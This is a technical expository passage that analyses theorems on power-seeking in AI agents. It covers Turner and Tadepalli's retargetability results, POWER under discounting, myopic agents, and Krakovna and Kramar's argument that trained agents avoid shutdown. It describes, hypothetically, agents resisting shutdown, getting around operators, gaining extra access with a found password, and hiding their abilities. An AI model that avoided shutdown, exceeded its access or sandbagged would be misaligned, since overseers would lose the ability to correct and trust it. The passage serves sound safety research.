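The average chance of survival over the six goals is two thirds for every rule in the table. Each ending has each utility equally often over the orbit, so a rule that depends only on utilities must pick each ending equally often on average. The average chance of death is therefore one third. Choosing better or worse only changes how that chance is spread over the goals. A maximiser always dies under two goals and never under the other four, while a random chooser has a one-in-three chance of dying under each.

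Suppose an agent can reach 1,001 endings with different utilities, and only one of them is death. A maximiser chooses death under one goal in 1,001. A satisficer whose threshold lets in the best 500 endings accepts death under about half of all goals, but it then picks death only once in 500 times. No goal makes the satisficer more likely to choose death than survival. Settling for "good enough" may make an agent safer in other ways, but by this count it doesn't weaken the tendency to stay alive, because most of the good enough endings also require staying alive.

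### Why expected utilities are enough

Turner and Tadepalli derive most of the proposition from a more general result, Theorem A.13. Under the same conditions on copies and the menu, it covers every rule that chooses using only the expected utilities of the options and the number of options, however it uses them. For example, a Pac-Man who always picks the second-best ending dies under the two goals that make death worth 5 and survives under the other four. The results also cover mixtures, such as tossing a coin to decide between satisficing and Boltzmann choice.

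The reason is that such a rule can't tell the outcomes apart by name. Suppose a goal u favours death, and let v be the same goal with the utilities of death and the cherry swapped. Under v, the rule sees the same numbers as before, but death and the cherry have changed places. So the cherry is now exactly as likely as death was, and death is as likely as the cherry was. This gives

p(death | v) = p(cherry | u) ≤ p(fruit | u) < p(death | u) = p(cherry | v) ≤ p(fruit | v).

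The equals signs come from the swap. The ≤ signs hold because the cherry is one of the fruits, so it can't be more likely than fruit. The < sign holds by the assumption that u favours death. Together, these relations show that v favours fruit. The same argument works for swapping death with the apple.

The two-to-one majority also requires that the two swaps never lead to the same goal. Suppose that swapping death with the cherry in u, and death with the apple in another death-favouring goal w, both gave v. The first swap doesn't involve the apple, so the apple is as likely under u as under v. Under v, the apple is as likely as death is under w. Since u favours death over all fruit, death must be less likely under w than under u. The same reasoning starting from w shows that death must be less likely under u than under w. This is a contradiction, so the two swaps always give different goals.

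This argument needs a symmetric menu, because otherwise a swap could change the numbers that the rule sees. Suppose Pac-Man can also take a 50–50 gamble between the cherry and the apple. Swapping death and the cherry turns this into a gamble between death and the apple, which isn't on the menu. Now compare certain death with the two certain fruits, for the Pac-Man who picks the second-best option:

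- If death is worth 10, he picks the fruit worth 5.
- If death is worth 5, so is the gamble. He picks death half the time and the gamble half the time, but never a certain fruit.
- If death is worth 0, he picks the gamble, which is worth 7.5.

Two goals favour getting a fruit for certain, two favour death and two tie, so there is no longer a majority. The majority returns if the gamble counts as survival, which is the natural way to count it, because four goals then favour survival and none favours death. As with the robot's unreliable doors, the guarantee fails without the exact symmetry, but the tendency can remain.

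### A rule that fails

The paper's example of a rule that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" one that always picks death. Permuting the goal doesn't change its choice, so it picks death under all six goals. The number of fruits makes no difference.

A Pac-Man who picked the cherry whatever his goal would still meet the definition. The condition only requires that an agent can be redirected away from the smaller set, here death, when a goal makes it favour that set, and no goal makes this Pac-Man favour death. So "retargetable" in the theorem does not always mean that changing an agent's goal can change what it does.

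A rule can also respond to its goal and still fail. Suppose Pac-Man maximises utility but has a habit of going left, towards the ghost, which adds 6 points to that route. He dies if death is worth 10, because 16 beats the best fruit's 5, and he dies if death is worth 5, because 11 beats 10. He survives only if death is worth 0, so he now dies under four of the six goals. Like the robot's learned left turn, the habit stays with the left-hand route when someone swaps the utilities.

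Even a weak habit breaks the guarantee, because the theorem covers every orbit. With 3 extra points, the six goals above would again favour survival by four to two, but with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the same 3 points make Pac-Man die under every goal. A heuristic policy may contain many such fixed preferences. Whether it tends towards the larger set then depends on which options they favour and how strong they are compared with the differences in utility.

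### What the proof still assumes

Tarsney includes Turner and Tadepalli's results among the theorems he criticises, but his objection about discounted rewards doesn't apply to Theorem A.13. The theorem allows utilities to be assigned to any kind of outcome, including whole histories or physical items the agent receives, and it covers agents that minimise utility or aim for second best. His objection about the situations the agent faces does apply, because the theorem requires the menu to be symmetric.

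Thorstad mentions in passing that many arguments for power-seeking assume agents are well described as having goals and optimising them, and that this assumption may not be obvious. Theorem A.13 does not require the agent to optimise. It still assumes that the agent has something like a goal, a set of numbers attached to outcomes, and that its choice depends on nothing about the options except those numbers.

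The rules also choose among endings, which takes some competence, because an agent can't choose an ending it doesn't know how to reach. If Pac-Man knows how to reach only death and the cherry, three of a maximiser's goals lead to death and three to the cherry. If he can't find any fruit, every rule that has to pick something will pick death, as the stubborn rule does.

The theorem covers agents that choose badly among outcomes, but it doesn't show that a given agent chooses among outcomes at all. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a rule can instead be retargetable over its immediate actions, as in their example of the first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They consider this kind of retargetability less concerning, but also less useful in practice.

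## What happens when an agent chooses one step at a time

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoiding traps and collecting treasure. Turner and Tadepalli use its opening screen to show that a rule can be retargetable over actions without being retargetable over outcomes. The player has five possible first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that down, which takes the player down a ladder, is the only first move that doesn't lead to death. (This is a hypothetical, not how the game works.)

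A one-step rule might assign a reward to each first move and pick the move with the highest reward, ignoring what happens next. Whenever this rule picks down, swapping the rewards of down and jump makes it pick jump, and the same works for the other three moves. The rule is therefore four-fold retargetable away from down, so the counting theorem applies. For at least four fifths of the reward assignments in every orbit, the other moves are at least as likely as down. If the five rewards all differ, the rule picks a deadly move in exactly four fifths of the orbit. If some are equal and the rule breaks ties at random, the chance of picking down still averages one in five over the orbit, because the rule depends only on the rewards.

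This is the same theorem that showed Pac-Man surviving under most goals. It shows that most goals favour the larger set, whatever that set contains. In Pac-Man, the smaller set contained death, but here it contains the one safe move.

A rule that always picks down isn't retargetable, and it survives under every goal. (In the three-ending Pac-Man, the rule that ignored the goal always died.) Turner and Tadepalli find the same four-to-one majority for a simple learner that tries out first moves, estimates their rewards by trial and error, and settles on the move with the highest estimate.

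Suppose instead that the agent looks at where its moves lead. Going down leaves nine different endings open, while the other four moves all lead to the same death. If the ten endings have different utilities, an agent that picks the best one goes down under nine goals out of ten. Rearranging the utilities of the nine good endings can change where it ends up, but not its first move. This agent is nine-fold retargetable from death to the other endings, but not from down to the other first moves. *Action-level* retargetability means that changing the goal redirects the next action, and *outcome-level* retargetability means that changing the goal redirects where the whole run ends. In this game, a tendency to stay alive requires outcome-level retargetability.

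Action-level counts also depend on the design of the controls. The majority is four to one because there are four deadly buttons, each with its own reward. With two deadly buttons, it would be two to one, even though the temple would be just as dangerous. If rewards belong to states instead, as in the 2021 theorems, all four deadly moves lead to the same state and share one reward. The greedy rule then compares only two rewards, so the agent survives for half of the goals.

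### Random moves and random destinations

A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost. A player who instead picks one of the game's possible final screens at random, and then plays to reach it, will probably have to survive the first level, because most final screens come after it. Neither player has a goal that affects what he picks, but the second can steer towards the screen he has picked.

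An agent can reach most outcomes only if it survives, and surviving takes particular actions at particular times. Random actions rarely include them. If random actions were usually enough to survive, almost any action would serve almost any goal, and survival would require no special behaviour for a theorem to predict.

Under the version of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for imperfect agents, having more options adds little for an agent that can't control where it ends up. Their example environment has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and only the long run counts. An agent that acts at random then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward, and would still have 1/2 with a thousand end states. Once the agent has learned to reach three of the five end states and picks the best of them, its POWER is 3/4. If it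 can reach all five, its POWER is 5/6.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli assign rewards to the screen at step 1,000, so the reward depends on where a whole run leads. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since a player who leaves can see other rooms and collect different items and scores. A rule that goes to a random reachable screen therefore tends to leave the room whatever the rewards are, while a rule that goes to the screen with the highest reward leaves under most ways of assigning rewards.

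These results concern the probability that the screen at step T belongs to a given set, when the agent starts at the beginning and follows its policy. Setting T to 1 gives the result of a single action, while setting it to 1,000 shows where a long run leads. The same agent can be retargetable at one value of T and not at another.

### When only the next reward counts

The 2021 theorems cover one agent that chooses one step at a time: the optimal policy at γ = 0. If every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, this agent is equally likely to take either branch of the fork in the 2021 paper, regardless of how much lies beyond each branch.

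At γ = 0, Proposition 6.9 guarantees only that keeping options open is "at least as likely", which a tie satisfies, so it doesn't show that myopic agents tend to keep options open. Thorstad correctly restates the comparison between the paper's left and right branches for any discount rate, but at γ = 0 the two branches tie exactly in every orbit where the rewards all differ.

Orbits with equal rewards are different because Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 0 as those that remain optimal as γ shrinks towards 0. Later rewards can therefore still settle a tie between two immediate rewards. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that policies defined this way always maximise the next reward. But some policies that maximise the next reward are not optimal in this sense, because they break ties in favour of options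 with worse later rewards.

The thesis gives probabilities that apply to the robot's building. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the probability that switching off is the best choice is (3 − γ)/6, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as γ rises from 0 to 1. If every reward is either 0 or 1 with equal chance, the probability is 10/24 whatever γ is. Immediate rewards are often tied in that case, and the tiny weight on the future usually makes the corridor the better choice. A robot that completely ignored the future and tossed a coin on ties would switch off half the time.

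Equal odds at γ = 0 also depend on actions having deterministic results. Suppose there are three possible next states, again with random rewards. One action leads to state 1, another leads to state 3, and a third leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. Turner notes that the action leading to state 1 is then more likely to be best than either alternative. The probabilities are 5/12 for the action leading to state 1, 4/12 for the one that always leads to state 3, and 3/12 for the gamble. Without the gamble, the other two actions would each be best half the time. Adding it lowers the probability for state 3 by twice as much as the probability for state 1. So a myopic agent can tend to favor some actions over others, but here the tendency comes from how the actions' outcomes overlap and has nothing to do with survival.

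In deterministic environments with no dominated options, Turner proves that any difference between two actions' chances of being optimal must vary with γ, because those chances are equal at γ = 0. The proof assumes that rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, so ties don't matter.

### Power in the short run

Which action seeks the most POWER depends on γ. Turner proves that at γ = 0, in a deterministic environment with rewards drawn independently from one distribution, it is the action that leads to the state with the most exits, such as a junction in a maze. At γ = 1, if an agent can stay where it is, no other action seeks more POWER than staying, because the agent can still go later to anywhere it could go now, and delay does not reduce the value of rewards.

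For example, suppose the robot can enter a lobby or a passage. The lobby has four doors, each leading to a different anteroom, but all four anterooms lead to the same cell, where the robot must stay forever. The passage has one door, leading to a hall with nine rooms, and the robot must stay forever in whichever room it chooses. With rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, the lobby's POWER at γ = 0 is 4/5, the expected value of the best of four anterooms, and the passage's is 1/2. At γ = 1, the lobby's POWER is 1/2, because every route from it ends in the same cell, and the passage's is 9/10. The passage has higher POWER than the lobby when γ is above 3/7.

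A myopic robot is equally likely to choose the lobby or the passage, even though the lobby has more POWER at γ = 0. It compares only the reward for being in the lobby with the reward for being in the passage. The figure of 4/5 describes the choice the robot will have once it is in the lobby, which a myopic robot doesn't consider. Only an agent that looks two steps ahead would favor a state for its POWER, even its short-term POWER.

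### How foresight becomes a tendency

This example, which is not from a paper, shows how quickly the tendency appears as γ rises. The robot can go left to one permanent state, or right to a hub and from there to whichever of k permanent states it prefers. All the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

Let L be the reward on the left, H the reward in the hub and M the highest of the k rewards beyond it. Going left earns L on every step. Going right earns H once and then M on every later step. After multiplying both totals by 1 − γ, the robot compares

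L with (1 − γ)H + γM.

The right-hand quantity is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0 and 1 as well. The chance that a random L falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The chance that going right is better is therefore the average value of the right-hand side. H averages 1/2 and M averages k/(k + 1), so

chance that right is better = (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1).

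| States beyond the hub | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 999 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

With k = 2, this is the robot's building, and the formula agrees with the one in Turner's thesis. In the first column, the number of options makes no difference. The chance of going right can't exceed (1 + γ)/2 however many states lie beyond the hub, so at γ = 0.1 it is at most 55%.

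Distance weakens the tendency further. If the robot has to pass through ten corridors to reach the nine states, the weight on M falls from γ to γ¹⁰. The chance that going right is better is then 0.86 at γ = 0.99, 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and barely above a half at γ = 0.5. Turner proves a corresponding rule for POWER, that each step without a choice moves some of the weight from the agent's later options to an ordinary average reward. Whether a given discount rate counts as far-sighted therefore depends on the layout of the building.

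Once in the hub, the myopic robot picks the best of the nine states, because the next reward there is also the one it will get forever. But it doesn't consider those states when deciding whether to enter the hub. In the long run, it averages a reward of about 0.78 per step, compared with 0.91 for a robot that plans for the distant future.

An agent with equal odds at a single fork can still be more likely to end the run one way than another. Suppose the robot must pass through ten corridors in a row to reach the nine rooms, and can switch itself off before entering each one. Before each corridor, a myopic robot compares the reward for being off with the reward for that corridor, so it reaches the rooms only if being off has a lower reward than every corridor. If the rewards all differ, this happens for one goal in eleven. As γ approaches 1, the robot becomes far-sighted and stays on for nine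 goals in ten. In this building, far-sighted robots therefore tend to stay on and myopic ones tend to switch off, even though a myopic robot has no bias at a fork between two rewards it hasn't compared before.

### Greedy choice with long-run scores

None of this applies to a step-by-step agent whose scores already include later consequences. Turner proves that if you replace each state's immediate reward with the state's long-run value, the policies that greedily maximise the new rewards are exactly the optimal policies for the old ones.

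With the original rewards in the robot's building, the long-run values at γ = 0.9 are 10 for off, 27 for the corridor, 30 for the workshop and 20 for the library. A robot with γ = 0 and those four values as its rewards behaves just like the far-sighted robot.

The translation also works in reverse. A robot at γ = 0.9 would switch off at the dock, as the myopic robot does, if the rewards were 0.1 for being off, −2.7 for the corridor, 0.3 for the workshop and 0.2 for the library. Turner proves that if a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward function at one γ, then for every other γ there is a reward function with the same optimal set, and there is another reward function for which it is the greedy set. So watching an agent in one fixed environment can't show whether it is myopic unless the observer also knows its rewards.

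Greedy and far-sighted agents still respond differently when someone changes the goal, which is what the theorems are about. If we rearrange the original rewards over the four states and recalculate the long-run values, we get the earlier count at γ = 0.9, with driving out best for 16 arrangements and switching off best for 8. If we instead rearrange the finished scores 10, 27, 30 and 20 directly, each option is best for 12.

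The counts differ because a long-run score depends on the rewards the agent can reach later. The corridor's score has to reflect the better of the two rooms behind it, so a high reward in either room raises it. Rearranging the scores after they are computed breaks that connection and can give the corridor a low score even when a room behind it has a high reward. Which count applies to a step-by-step agent depends on whether a new goal leads to new long-run scores or only changes the numbers attached to its next actions.

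Long-run scores can come from the agent's own planning or from someone else's, as with the overseer in MONA. They can also arise unintentionally. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always raises its reward in the current round and lowers it in the next. An agent that optimises only its present reward should therefore defect every time, and one that cooperates is responding to an incentive it was meant to ignore. The paper shows that making learners myopic is harder than it looks, so an agent labelled "myopic" may still have scores that depend on future rewards.

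### Habits that keep options open

An agent can also keep its options open without calculating long-run scores. Suppose a software agent has learned to copy every file before editing it, because copies often helped during training. The habit lets the agent restore the original file, even if nothing in the agent represents what the copy is for. No theorem shows that an agent must learn this habit, and one that had learned to delete old copies to save space would remove the same option just as reliably.

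A habit of this kind can affect choices as much as foresight does. At the earlier fork with nine states beyond the hub, a myopic robot that had learned to add half a point to the hub's reward would go right whenever L is less than H + 0.5, which happens 87.5% of the time. That is slightly more often than the robot that weighs up all nine states at γ = 0.9. If the habit took away half a point instead, the myopic robot would go right only 12.5% of the time.

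The two robots are easy to tell apart if someone can alter the building. With eight of the nine states sealed off, the far-sighted robot has no reason on average to favour the hub, so its chance of going right drops to a half. The robot with the habit still goes right 87.5% of the time. The counting theorems are about agents like the far-sighted robot, whose choice depends on what lies beyond the hub. A habit may produce the same behaviour today, but we can't infer from the theorems when the habit will appear or how far it will extend.

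Preferring places with more exits is a sensible rule of thumb for an agent that cares about the distant future but can't see that far. Suppose such a robot can see only as far as the hub. It knows that nine states lie beyond the hub, but not their rewards. Its best estimate of the highest of those rewards is 0.9, so it goes right unless L is above 0.9, which happens a tenth of the time. A robot that could see all nine rewards would also go left a tenth of the time, though under different goals. A short view can make keeping options open more useful as a guide, whereas a low γ removes the reason to do so.

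A trained agent may keep following such a rule when it no longer helps. It may still prefer places with many exits when none of them leads anywhere useful, much as the key-collecting agent kept gathering keys it didn't need. An observer who sees the agent keeping its options open in one setting can't tell whether it has a goal that those options would serve.

### Selecting among whole runs

Foresight can also enter after the agent has finished. Suppose a developer has an agent attempt a task 100 times and keeps the best attempt. In 2% of the runs, the agent happens to gain extra access, perhaps because it tries a password it found in a file, and only those runs complete the task. The chance that at least one of the 100 runs is of this kind is

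1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

assuming the runs are independent. So the attempt the developer keeps involves extra access about 87% of the time, even though the agent gains it only 2% of the time. No step in any of the runs needs to have looked ahead to what the access would be good for. The developer's comparison of finished runs does that work.

This resembles the best-of-k rule, but the theorem about that rule assumes that every option is equally likely to come up. An agent's habits and abilities make some runs more common than others, so one has to know how often each run occurs before working out the effect of selection.

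It also matters whether the extra access is needed. Suppose another 8% of runs complete the task in an ordinary way, and the developer picks at random among the successes. With 100 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but selection will raise the share of runs involving extra access only from 2% to about 20%. If ordinary runs succeeded at the same rate as those with extra access, selection would leave the share at 2%. A developer who gave ordinary successes a higher score could push the share below 2%.

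Selecting the best run can't help if the right kind of run never occurs. Suppose a task has ten successive bottlenecks, each like the first move in the hypothetical Montezuma's Revenge, where only one of five actions lets the agent continue. An agent with a 0.2 chance of getting through each one passes all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Keeping the best of 100 runs improves that only to about 1 in 100,000. An agent with a 0.95 chance at each bottleneck passes all ten about 60% of the time, and keeping the best of five runs raises that to about 99%.

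These figures treat the bottlenecks as independent, which real ones may not be, since an agent that misunderstands a door the first time may misunderstand every door. But they show how a modest difference at each step can separate an agent that almost never reaches the later options from one that usually does. With a hundred bottlenecks instead of ten, even the agent that gets each one right 95% of the time would pass them all only about 6 times in 1,000.

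### Checking the whole run

Testing whether the counting theorem applies to a step-by-step agent therefore requires changing its goal, letting it run to the end and seeing which outcomes become more or less likely. Checking only whether its next action changes isn't enough. The greedy player in Montezuma's Revenge does change its next action when given a new goal, but it dies under most goals. An agent that plans its way to any of the nine good endings goes down the ladder for nearly all of them, so its next action usually stays the same even when its ending changes.

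The run should include everything that affects the final result. If an overseer supplies scores or a developer discards the worst attempts, a test without that step is a test of a different decision rule. The length of the run also matters. In the building with ten corridors, a test that stopped after the first step would show the myopic robot switching off for half of the goals, but by the end of the last corridor it has switched off for ten in eleven.

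## What the results say about policies produced by training

A trained agent often has no goal that anyone can change between runs. For example, the robot still turns left after someone swaps the rewards of the two rooms. But a new robot trained from scratch on the swapped rewards would probably learn to turn right.

Turner and Tadepalli apply their counting theorem to the training process itself. They treat training as the decision-maker, the reward function as its parameter, and the trained policy as its choice. One reward function can lead to many different policies because training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting weights and in what the agent tries. Each policy, run from the starting state, reaches some outcomes more often than others. Averaging over the policies gives the probability that training on a given reward function produces an agent that ends up in a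 given set of outcomes. Theorem 3.6 applies to that probability.

The theorem can cover a trained robot that follows heuristics and looks only one step ahead, because it depends on where the robot ends up and whether training on a different reward function would have produced a robot that ends up somewhere else. The conclusion is therefore about many possible robots, with a batch for each reward function. It doesn't predict what one finished robot will do in a building it has never seen.

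### When a training process qualifies

Turner has stated a condition under which training produces a majority of this kind, the *training retargetability criterion*. Let B contain n copies of a smaller set A, each obtained by a swap φ, and let f(A | u) be the chance that training on the reward function u produces a policy that ends up in A. The criterion requires that

f(A | u) ≤ f(φA | φu)

for every swap and every reward function in a set that stays the same under permutation. If it holds, B has at least an n-to-one majority in every orbit.

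For the robot, let A be the off state and let φ swap "off" with "workshop". After the rewards for the two are swapped, training must be at least as likely to produce a robot that goes to the workshop as it was to produce one that switches off before the swap. The same must hold for the library.

In practice it could easily be worse, because a switch at the dock is easier to discover than a room at the end of a corridor. Suppose that rewarding only the off state yields robots that switch off 95% of the time and otherwise go to a room, while rewarding only one of the rooms yields robots that reach it 60% of the time and otherwise switch off. The criterion is not met, since 60 is less than 95, yet robots are still more likely to go to a room than to switch off under two of the three goals. The criterion is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for this to hold under a majority of goals. If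 only 30% of robots learned to reach the rewarded room, switching off would be more likely under all three goals.

Turner likes the criterion because people can test it. Nobody can write down the distribution of policies that a large neural network might learn, but a developer can train agents on various reward functions in a simulator and count where they end up. Results from a few reward functions can refute the criterion, but they can't establish it for all reward functions. Turner also notes that trained policies might deliberately hide their abilities, which would make the training process look harder to redirect than it is.

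The test also has an advantage over the theorems about optimal policies, because an irregularity that never occurs during training can't affect which policy training produces. If the robot's doors send it to the wrong place once in a million trips and training lasts a thousand trips, the doors will almost certainly work perfectly throughout. Those doors break the exact symmetry that the optimal-policy theorems rely on, but Turner expects, without proving it, that this matters much less for the trained policy.

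Turner and Tadepalli's simple learner of first moves is retargetable because it usually finds the best one. It gets 100 tries at five actions with fixed rewards and spends a fraction ε of them exploring. Its chance of settling on the best action is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰,

which is 92% if it explores a tenth of the time. Wherever the highest reward is, the learner will probably find it, so moving that reward moves its choice.

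Turner gives an example in which this fails. Out of a trillion actions, two lead to one outcome, and the rest are split evenly between two other outcomes. A learner that tries 100 actions at random has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of trying either of those two actions, so giving their outcome the highest reward would almost never change what it learns.

### Two learners in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became a standard test of exploration because it gives almost no reward until the player makes a long series of correct moves. Turner and Tadepalli use it to compare real training algorithms, relying on scores published by other researchers rather than running their own experiments.

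In this set-up, the agent earns reward at the end of a run for the items it is holding. There are four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets), each with its own weight, so a reward function is four numbers and retargeting means permuting them. The first room holds a key, which the agent needs in order to leave. The other kinds of item are in other rooms.

Plain DQN, an early algorithm for training neural networks to play Atari games, scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picks up the first key. If so, it never receives any of the rewards that the four weights determine, so it learns the same behaviour whatever the weights are, and no reward function of this kind can get it out of the first room.

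Suppose a better algorithm can also explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. Turner and Tadepalli consider weights that are all positive and all different. They argue that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would go and get the sword. Swapping the two weights would therefore make it leave. But their list of what the agent can end up holding includes a sword and a key together, which are worth more than the key alone under any positive weights. An agent that reliably found the pair would therefore leave the first room whatever the positive weights were.

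Go-Explore, one of the first algorithms to solve the game, records the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Turner and Tadepalli expect that different rewards could steer it towards a wide range of outcomes, because it can discover most of the possible final inventories and remember how to reach them. This is a judgement about its exploration, whereas their proof covers a perfect maximiser of item-based rewards. They prove that, in every orbit, at least three times as many weightings favour leaving the first room as favour staying.

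Even the best exploration doesn't help with one reward function, in which all four weights are zero. Permuting the weights then changes nothing, and an agent with no reward to learn from tends to stay where it started. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case.

DQN fails partly because the rewards give it so little guidance. If a designer added small rewards for getting closer to the key, DQN might learn to fetch it. An algorithm that needs less help of this kind can meet the criterion for a wider range of reward functions, so "retargetable" describes a training process together with the rewards people might give it.

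### Whether better training is easier to redirect

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training algorithms tend to be more retargetable. They argue that people value a training process for being able to teach many tasks, which means getting agents to bring about many different outcomes. They imagine rewarding an agent only for being in the first state of the game. Any reasonable algorithm will teach it to stay there. Moving that reward to the final state should produce an agent that beats the game, but in 2022 most algorithms couldn't do this with so little guidance.

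They explained in the same way why the agents of the time were harmless. They said this was because those agents couldn't learn the long series of actions needed to resist their designers, rather than because staying switched on was no use for their tasks.

Turner has used the game Minecraft to illustrate how agents' behavior should change as training improves. Suppose developers reward agents for reaching various patches of a huge map. Poorly trained agents will wander near the start, whichever patch is rewarded. Most patches are far away, so well-trained agents should share some early steps, such as taming a horse and getting to the Nether, where traveling one block covers eight in the ordinary world. This prediction is specific enough to check, although the theorems don't strictly cover Minecraft because the agent sees only part of the world.

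The argument is persuasive for exploration, which separates DQN from Go-Explore, but weaker as a claim about capability in general. Turner himself points out that imitation learning isn't retargetable by a reward function. An agent trained to copy experts can become very capable as the experts and the data improve, but permuting rewards can't redirect it because its training doesn't use any. It is also biased towards what the experts did, which rarely includes seizing control.

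Results about endless training also may not hold for actual training, which stops after a finite time. Value iteration, a textbook method that repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, finds an optimal policy in the limit, and optimal policies tend to keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a decision rule has a majority in the limit, then "under rather mild conditions" it will have one after some finite time. They don't prove this or specify the conditions.

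The conjecture certainly requires some conditions. For example, a training process could produce robots that, after t rounds, switch off with probability 1/2 + 1/(2t) whatever their goal. In the limit, the robots are equally likely to switch off or stay on, which satisfies the theorem's inequality in favour of staying on. But after any finite number of rounds, they are more likely to switch off, whatever their goal. Even where the conjecture holds, it doesn't establish how much training is enough. In the trillion-action example, a learner trying actions at random would need about 350 billion tries for an even chance of finding the rare outcome.

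### Power for an agent that doesn't know everything

Limited training also changes which states are useful to an agent. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER for imperfect agents that replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would come up with for each reward function.

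In their environment with five end states, the left branch leads to two that are easy to reach. The right branch leads to the other three, including the two that are almost impossible to find. With rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1 and only the long run counting, the two branches have these values:

| | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that can't find the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |
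| Optimal agent | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The partly trained agent can choose between two end states if it goes left but has effectively only one if it goes right. Going left therefore gives it more power, in terms of the options it can use, while an optimal agent gains more power by going right.

Their behaviour differs in the same way. The partly trained agent knows three end states, and the best of them is on the left two thirds of the time. An optimal agent knows all five, and the best is on the right three fifths of the time. More training would therefore shift the agent's tendency from left to right, even if the environment and the range of goals stayed the same.

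Similarly, if the agent would have to get around an operator to stay on and does not know how, the outcomes it could reach only by staying on add nothing to its options.

### Goals that fit the training data

A result about where agents end up in their training environment does not establish what they will do in a new one. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation it never met during training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they simplify to a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used.

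The central idea is the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are the best ones in the states it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behaviour there. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

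In the new situation, one action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, and the others lead elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training, that no reward is negative, and that the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. The agent can keep returning to a *recurrent* state and collect its reward each time.

Suppose the robot faces this choice in a new building with the same layout of a corridor and two rooms. At γ = 0.9, going to the workshop and staying there counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits, while switching off counts as one visit to the off state. If the reward is 30 for being off, 3 for the workshop, 2 for the library and 0 for the corridor, the robot switches off, because 30 is more than 9 × 3 = 27. If the rewards for "off" and "workshop" are swapped, switching off is worth 3 and staying in the workshop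 is worth 9 × 30 = 270, so the robot goes to the workshop.

The proof generalises this swap. If shutting down is best, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any recurrent state that offers more than one discounted visit, because otherwise the agent would do better to go to that recurrent state. Swapping the two states' rewards therefore makes shutting down a mistake. Each swap moves the high reward to a different state, so the new goals are all different and the counting theorem applies. If n recurrent states offer more than one discounted visit, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ties aside.

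The number n depends on γ. In the robot's new building, both rooms count if γ is above 1/2, which gives a two-thirds majority. With ten corridors in front of the rooms, γ has to be above about 0.84 for both to count. A fully myopic agent gets no more than one discounted visit to any state, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The swaps must also leave the agent's training behaviour optimal, or the new goals wouldn't belong to the set. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they do, because swapping the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect the rewards the agent received in training. But the agent might have been able to reach the new situation from the training environment, even though it never did. If a swap placed a reward of 270 there, a far-sighted agent would have had reason to leave the training environment, and its training behaviour would no longer be optimal. The argument is stronger if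 the agent couldn't have reached the new situation during training.

Rewarding shutdown only once matters more than the count does. Suppose all rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9. If the off state gives its reward on every step, as in the earlier version of the building, switching off is best for 35% of goals. If it gives its reward once, switching off is best for about 1 goal in 1,000. The off state is equally likely to have the highest reward in both versions, so the difference comes from a modelling choice about whether being off can continue to have value.

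The requirement that rewards not be negative is just as important. Designers often give agents a small negative reward at each step to make them work quickly. If the four rewards in the new building are −1, −2, −3 and −4, switching off is best in all 24 arrangements, because it stops the losses.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and say they would like others to relax them and investigate how likely they are to hold. The assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set is the one most at odds with their own example. A goal picked at random would usually assign rewards with no pattern to unseen CoinRun levels. The agent in the experiment instead ran to the end of the level, as it had always done, as though it had learned a much simpler goal. Krakovna and Kramar warn about this kind of unintended goal, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

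### Reward as a training signal

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal. A robot with only the habit "drive out, turn left" has no reward function for the theorem to permute. In a new building, the habit might take the robot to the off switch or away from it, depending on where the switch is.

Turner's best-known objection to his own earlier work, made in 2022, is that reward is generally not what trained agents aim for. In the widely used policy-gradient methods, the reward determines how much each update raises or lowers the chance that the agent repeats its recent choices in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the agent is probably responding to rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the agent later works out that the button produces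 reward, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

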